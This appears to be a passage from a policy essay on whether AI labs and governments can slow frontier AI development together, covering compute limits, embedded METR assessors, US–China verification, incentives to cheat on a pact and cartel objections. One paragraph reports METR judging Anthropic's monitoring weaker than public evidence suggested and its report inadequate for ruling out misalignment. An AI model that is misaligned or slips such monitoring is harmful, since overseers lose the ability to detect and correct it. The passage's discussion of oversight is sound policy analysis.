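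Better algorithms make a joint slowdown harder every year. Kaplan thinks they have contributed more than computing power has to the recent growth in model capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, Horinger's five weeks would shrink to about six days after one year and about one day after two. A limit of 10^26 operations would also allow much more capable models each year, unless someone kept lowering it. Algorithms are also hard to monitor and contain, because satellites can't photograph them and employees can memorize them and take them elsewhere.

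A limit on the total computing power a lab uses for research would be harder to evade than a limit on single training runs, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But to enforce such a limit, someone would have to monitor how the chips are used.

Outside assessors can do some of this. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. An assessor working inside a lab could notice a secret training run long before a rival saw the finished AI model, which would shorten the delay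 in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Assessors can check what a lab does more easily than whether its models are safe. In a review published in October, METR guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be more dangerous. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review is encouraging about what assessors can learn and say, but less encouraging about any rule that requires proof of safety before the next step.

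Verification is even harder between countries. Amodei's plan for American companies relies on assessors who sit among the staff, and it's hard to imagine China letting Americans do that at DeepSeek, or the United States letting Chinese officials into OpenAI. The incident hotline only passes on what a government chooses to report.

### The objection that a pact rewards cheating

Gan points out that a lab gets ahead of its rivals if it secretly breaks an agreement they are keeping. When every lab follows a common rule, none gains on the others, so a secret advance improves a lab's odds of winning just as it would in an open race.

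Gan's formulas also show that a stricter agreement is more tempting to break. Suppose one of three labs secretly goes back to a research share of 50% while the other two comply:

| Agreement | Cheat's chance of the prize | Rise in the cheat's expected payoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The common rule with no deadline** | 33% → 96% | About 40% | 6% → 39% |
| **A common rule that adds at most 12 months** | 33% → 55% | About 7% | 47% → 59% |

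A lab that cheats on the stricter rule gets years ahead of labs that have almost stopped. Cheating on the milder rule gains it little, even if nobody notices, and a modest chance of being caught and punished could be enough to deter it. This favors starting with a limit that inspectors can enforce, although the milder rule leaves a terrible risk in place even when everyone obeys.

The risk of cheating makes quick detection important, but it doesn't necessarily rule out an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that slow down together protect themselves by racing again as soon as they see a rival break away, so a cheater's advantage depends on how long it goes undetected. A company also has more ways to get ahead unseen when there are no inspectors.

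China is the harder case, since an American limit wouldn't bind it. Amodei proposes keeping the export controls on chips while seeking an agreement, so that China can't easily use a slowdown to overtake the United States. The controls would protect a slower American industry for as long as they work. They may also make China less willing to agree, because it would be promising to slow down while it was behind and its chip supply was restricted.

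### The objection that a pact protects the leaders

Trent says the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public.

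The leader has the most to lose from a limit on how advanced the best models may be, because the limit gives everyone else time to catch up. Fixed costs, however, do protect large companies. A new lab may struggle to pay for auditors, a safety team and monitoring that takes a large share of its computing power, while Google could easily afford them. In its policy, Anthropic suggests that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. They could do this by setting a threshold that exempts any lab whose models are well behind the best.

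Companies that agree among themselves to improve their products more slowly also look much like a cartel. Gan's common rule could be criticized for this because it maximizes the labs' combined payoff without counting the effects on their customers. Gan thinks competition authorities can distinguish agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices and output, but doesn't claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless. American law already allows some joint research and standard-setting if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

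A government could avoid much of this by setting the limit itself. The labs wouldn't have to agree with one another, and Karpf's complaint about who sets the pace would mostly no longer apply. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* moves partway toward this by calling for joint action by the labs, combined with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. Incumbents would still lobby over the details, and they know more about the technology than the officials writing the rule.
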